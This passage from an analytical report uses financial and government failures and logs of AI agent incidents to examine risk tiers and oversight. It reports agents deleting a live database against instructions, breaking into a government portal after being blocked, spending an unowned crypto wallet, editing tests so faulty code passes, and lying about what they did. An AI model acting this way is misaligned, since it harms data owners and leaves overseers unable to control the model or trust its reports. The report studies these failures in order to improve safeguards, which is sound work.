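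People sometimes divide cash deposits for a similar reason. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, counting a customer's transactions on the same day together. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money is legal. A deposit of $9,500 may therefore be more suspicious than one of $10,500, although it is below the reporting threshold.

Manipulation also makes a threshold's effect harder to measure. Researchers often compare cases just above a threshold with cases just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold point out that their results violate this assumption, because officials chose which contracts fell below the threshold.

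### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Small transactions can also add up to a disastrous loss without anyone trying to avoid a limit. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, used software that split each large "parent" order for shares into small "child" orders and sent them to the market. The software was supposed to stop once the child orders had filled the parent order.

In 2012, Knight changed the software, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the old code once had a feature that stopped it when the parent order was full. Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code.

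On August 1, orders for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange triggered the defect. The software no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, it sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt.

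These orders lost about $115 each on average. An approver who saw one by itself would have had little reason to stop it, and a rule requiring approval for any trade that could lose $10,000 might have let nearly all of them through.

The US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to control both individual orders and their total. According to Mondaq's summary, brokers' systems must address duplicate orders, erroneous orders (such as one with an absurd price or size), and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The limits on the total matter most in a case like Knight's, where each order looked normal.

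The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control for comparing the orders leaving its software with those that had entered it. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding the limit did not automatically stop the trading. Staff received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule.

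Spending limits for AI agents can also leave the total uncontrolled, as with the newer Agent Payments Protocol's limits on single purchases.

### Robodebt and Horizon

Even a limit on the total amount limits only the money involved. A false debt can do damage that a refund doesn't repair, so financial harm is not necessarily mild just because someone can pay the money back.

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in six months, loses his job and correctly claims benefits for the next six. Averaging assigns him A$1,000 every two weeks for the whole year, so he appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

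The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. A court ruled the debt recovery scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. Somebody could also lose A$2,000 through a mistaken purchase, but they wouldn't be accused of cheating or pursued by debt collectors.

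In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that the robodebt policy had resulted in at least three known suicides and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to BBC News' *Robodebt*. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reported that the deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases, but not the scheme as a whole.

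The UK Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office held the people who ran its branches responsible for the missing money, and many went to prison or lost their businesses. The public inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. But the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to the inquiry's report, quoted in STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*.

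The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) says that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. The Post Office gave this number when the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, asked how many such deaths it knew of. Williams considered it a real possibility that Horizon had caused all 13, but did not make a definite finding. *'Disastrous human impact'* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that at least 59 other people had contemplated suicide and blamed Horizon or the Post Office.

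The Australian finding on cause is therefore firmer than the British one, although neither gives a reliable total. Australia has roughly 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year, so about 45 of the 381,000 people would be expected to die by suicide each year even without Robodebt. Comparing suicide rates would not easily have revealed a few additional deaths, and officials could learn of them only by looking into individual cases.

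## Logs and incident reports from AI agents in use

Software can log every tool call an AI agent makes, so developers can investigate cases without waiting for a complaint. They can study both ordinary actions and ones that went wrong, if the log lets them tell the two apart.

### A million tool calls, judged one at a time

The Anthropic analysis of 998,481 tool calls found that about 0.8% were irreversible. It estimated that about 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and that about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

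A Claude model made all these judgments, and the 73% is an upper bound. Staff checked its work and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a log can contain a person's message only because the agent's job is to moderate it. However, some customers may have people review the results later, which the model couldn't detect.

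The averages also don't show whether people supervised the irreversible calls. If they supervised those as often as other calls, about 2,200 of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample ran with no human involved.

Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who approve fewer steps. Neither explanation has much to do with how much harm a mistake would cause.

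The model could read the conversation that led up to a call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. If an agent read a customer list in one request and posted a file to a public website in another, each call could look harmless even though together they leaked the list.

The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not tasks. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The real chance is likely to be lower because these calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but a gate that stops them could still interrupt many long tasks.

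### Risk and autonomy scores

The model also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

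| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
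| Checking whether systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In Anthropic's examples, agents had the same autonomy when they stole keys as when they checked that a system was running. Most of the other examples look more like a tiered scheme, with less autonomy for more dangerous work. But Anthropic chose the examples because they were extreme in either risk or autonomy, so they overstate how much autonomy falls as risk rises. Across all the groups, risk was mostly low while autonomy varied widely, and only a few groups scored high on both.

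Some of the riskiest actions probably weren't real. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests, and it can't tell whether anyone carried out the trades. The averages also hide differences within a group, since a $5 trade and a $50,000 trade both count as trading cryptocurrency. Meeting reminders have a low risk score even though nobody can unsend an email, so the model evidently didn't rate actions as risky just because they were irreversible.

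### How users change the tiers

Users can weaken a category without changing its definition, most simply by approving every action in it. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts when it introduced auto mode, and 97% in August 2026. At that rate, the prompts do little to separate grave actions from mild ones.

Users reject plans (39%) far more often than permission prompts, perhaps partly because they prefer another approach. A plan is also easier to judge because it describes the work in words, while a permission prompt usually shows a command whose effects the user has to work out.

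Standing permissions change which actions need the user's approval. A user who is tired of approving Python scripts can tell Claude Code to allow every Python command. This replaces a category based on what an action might do with one based on the first word of the command, even though a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start almost any other program.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. If all three percentages are of the same group, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything without a prompt.

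A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, which puts every action in the same tier. 62% of users had turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A user might choose that option during a harmless test and forget about it by the time the agent is working on something valuable.

Auto mode partly reverses this by suspending the broadest standing permissions, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a block, but it is hard to say how much harm these blocks prevent without knowing how many were mistakes.

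### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two ways of approving actions in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on Anthropic's scales for severity and authorization.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap persisted at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

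These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged all 63 sessions in each mode that did serious harm. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes did equal harm. The pipeline could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for instance, those sessions were longer. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either mode or the share that the pipeline flagged.

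The users probably differed too. Auto mode was still optional, and people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing different work. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have triggered a prompt, because many users have broad standing permissions. If so, the comparison measures manual approval as people use it, which is useful for choosing a default but doesn't help much in judging how well careful review works.

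The grading may also favor auto mode. Auto mode's classifier is weakest at judging authorization, and the grader had to make the same kind of judgment. If the grader shares this weakness, it would tend to miss the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. The result is still consistent with the test in which a classifier caught far more planted commands than people did, so auto mode may well be safer than typical manual approval, though how much safer is much less certain.

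### What agents do to people's files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the paper that introduced the YoloFS undo system, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and the other 83 described weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm.

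In the 207 cases of harm or attack, the most common problem was overwriting or otherwise changing files (44%), followed by deleting them (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). Some agents replaced working code with placeholder text or emptied files entirely. Many permission rules treat edits as milder than deletions, even though an edit that removes a file's contents leaves it as useless as deleting it would. In about 58% of the cases, the harm occurred inside the project, where Claude Code allows ordinary edits without a check.

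Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, including 17% where the user got part of the data back. Another 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. These percentages are consistent with the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible, because people rarely post complaints about losses they can quickly reverse. The reports also can't show which agent is safest. Claude Code was involved in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but nobody knows how many actions each had taken.

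In 80 of the 290 reports, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without approval. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion for a minor task, removing some duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent not to change the code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible."

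Only Lemkin's instruction put the live database off limits. Replit had not fully separated live databases from development databases, so the agent could delete live data during ordinary development work. The deletion belonged in the category of changes to live systems, which need approval or a technical barrier. Replit began to separate the two kinds of database over the following weekend.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin soon posted that "the rollback did work", in a message that LatestLY reproduced, and SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed the recovery. According to NDTV, Masad said the product had backups that a user could restore with one click. If an agent wrongly labels a loss as irreversible, the user may give up on recovering the data, and a recoverable loss can become permanent.

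If the data was restored, anything Lemkin had done since the saved version could also disappear, like the colleague's edit in the recovery tests. The Stack quoted a notice saying that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits.

Some records have the wrong category. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly describes the loss as permanent in text that appears to be AI-generated. A researcher counting irreversible incidents from such entries would include this one by mistake.

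### "Cancel my job"

A smaller case comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It may have been the wrong job, and may have belonged to somebody else.

The user had clearly asked for their own job to be canceled, which is a routine request. The command to delete a colleague's job differs only in the job's name, but that action is neither routine nor authorized. Anthropic doesn't say whether the deletion went through. The owner of a deleted job can usually restart it but loses any results the program hadn't saved, which could be anywhere from a minute to a week of work.

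The number of targets can matter as much as who owns them. In a long session at the company, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the commands before they ran. Stopping one process is usually minor, so the severity here came almost entirely from the number of targets.

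### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), websites repeatedly blocked the model, and it looked for ways around the blocks. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it read public and non-public files and wrote to an internal server.

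The task began as reading public web pages, the mildest category. When the agent met a block and went around it, the task became unauthorized access to a government system, and a category assigned at the start would no longer have fit. The case also supports the rule in Waghmare and Sufi's replay that visiting a web page should not always count as ordinary reading.

Staff can delete a file and close the security hole, but they cannot undo OpenAI's model's reading of the non-public files. The breach was therefore irreversible by a strict definition, although the known direct harm was small. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal held non-sensitive information and that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed anyone's personal data. The same actions on a portal full of patient records would have been far worse.

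The government learned of the breach 12 weeks later. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The company wrote that the model had been able to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files and create "a small test file", but that there was no evidence it had deleted data or read patient records. The agency's staff found the email the next day and confirmed the security hole on September 15.

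### Paying with a stranger's wallet

Eight days after the Medicare breach, another OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model found the wallet's details in public while completing a test and used the money to make a payment that the task required. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission and then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned."

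A rule based on the amount could easily have allowed this payment. The money was someone else's, so the payment belonged in a category that requires the owner's consent, however small the sum. Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be canceled, so the owner would get the money back only if someone chose to return it. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

### Harms missing from the records

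By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Forlini reports that an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

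In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to causing harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and made false claims about what it had done 11% of the time. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. Harm that nobody notices normally goes unreported, so the true share of harms that users never notice is probably well above 8%.

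Other harms go unrecorded because the action looked too ordinary to examine. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that changed a test so that a faulty program would pass it. Editing a test is routine work inside a project, so it can go through without a permission prompt or a classifier check. If the fault reaches customers a month later, the company may record it as an ordinary software bug. A safety pipeline built to detect deletions and leaks would also miss it.

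*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information about their agents' activity and give it to investigators on request. Such records would help explain known incidents, but a company would have to examine a random sample of unflagged actions to find the rest.

Even a fairly large sample might not be enough. If reviewers thoroughly checked 3,000 unflagged actions and found none that belonged in a grave category, the true share of such actions could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, unflagged grave actions cost the invented company more than all the grave actions it reviewed.
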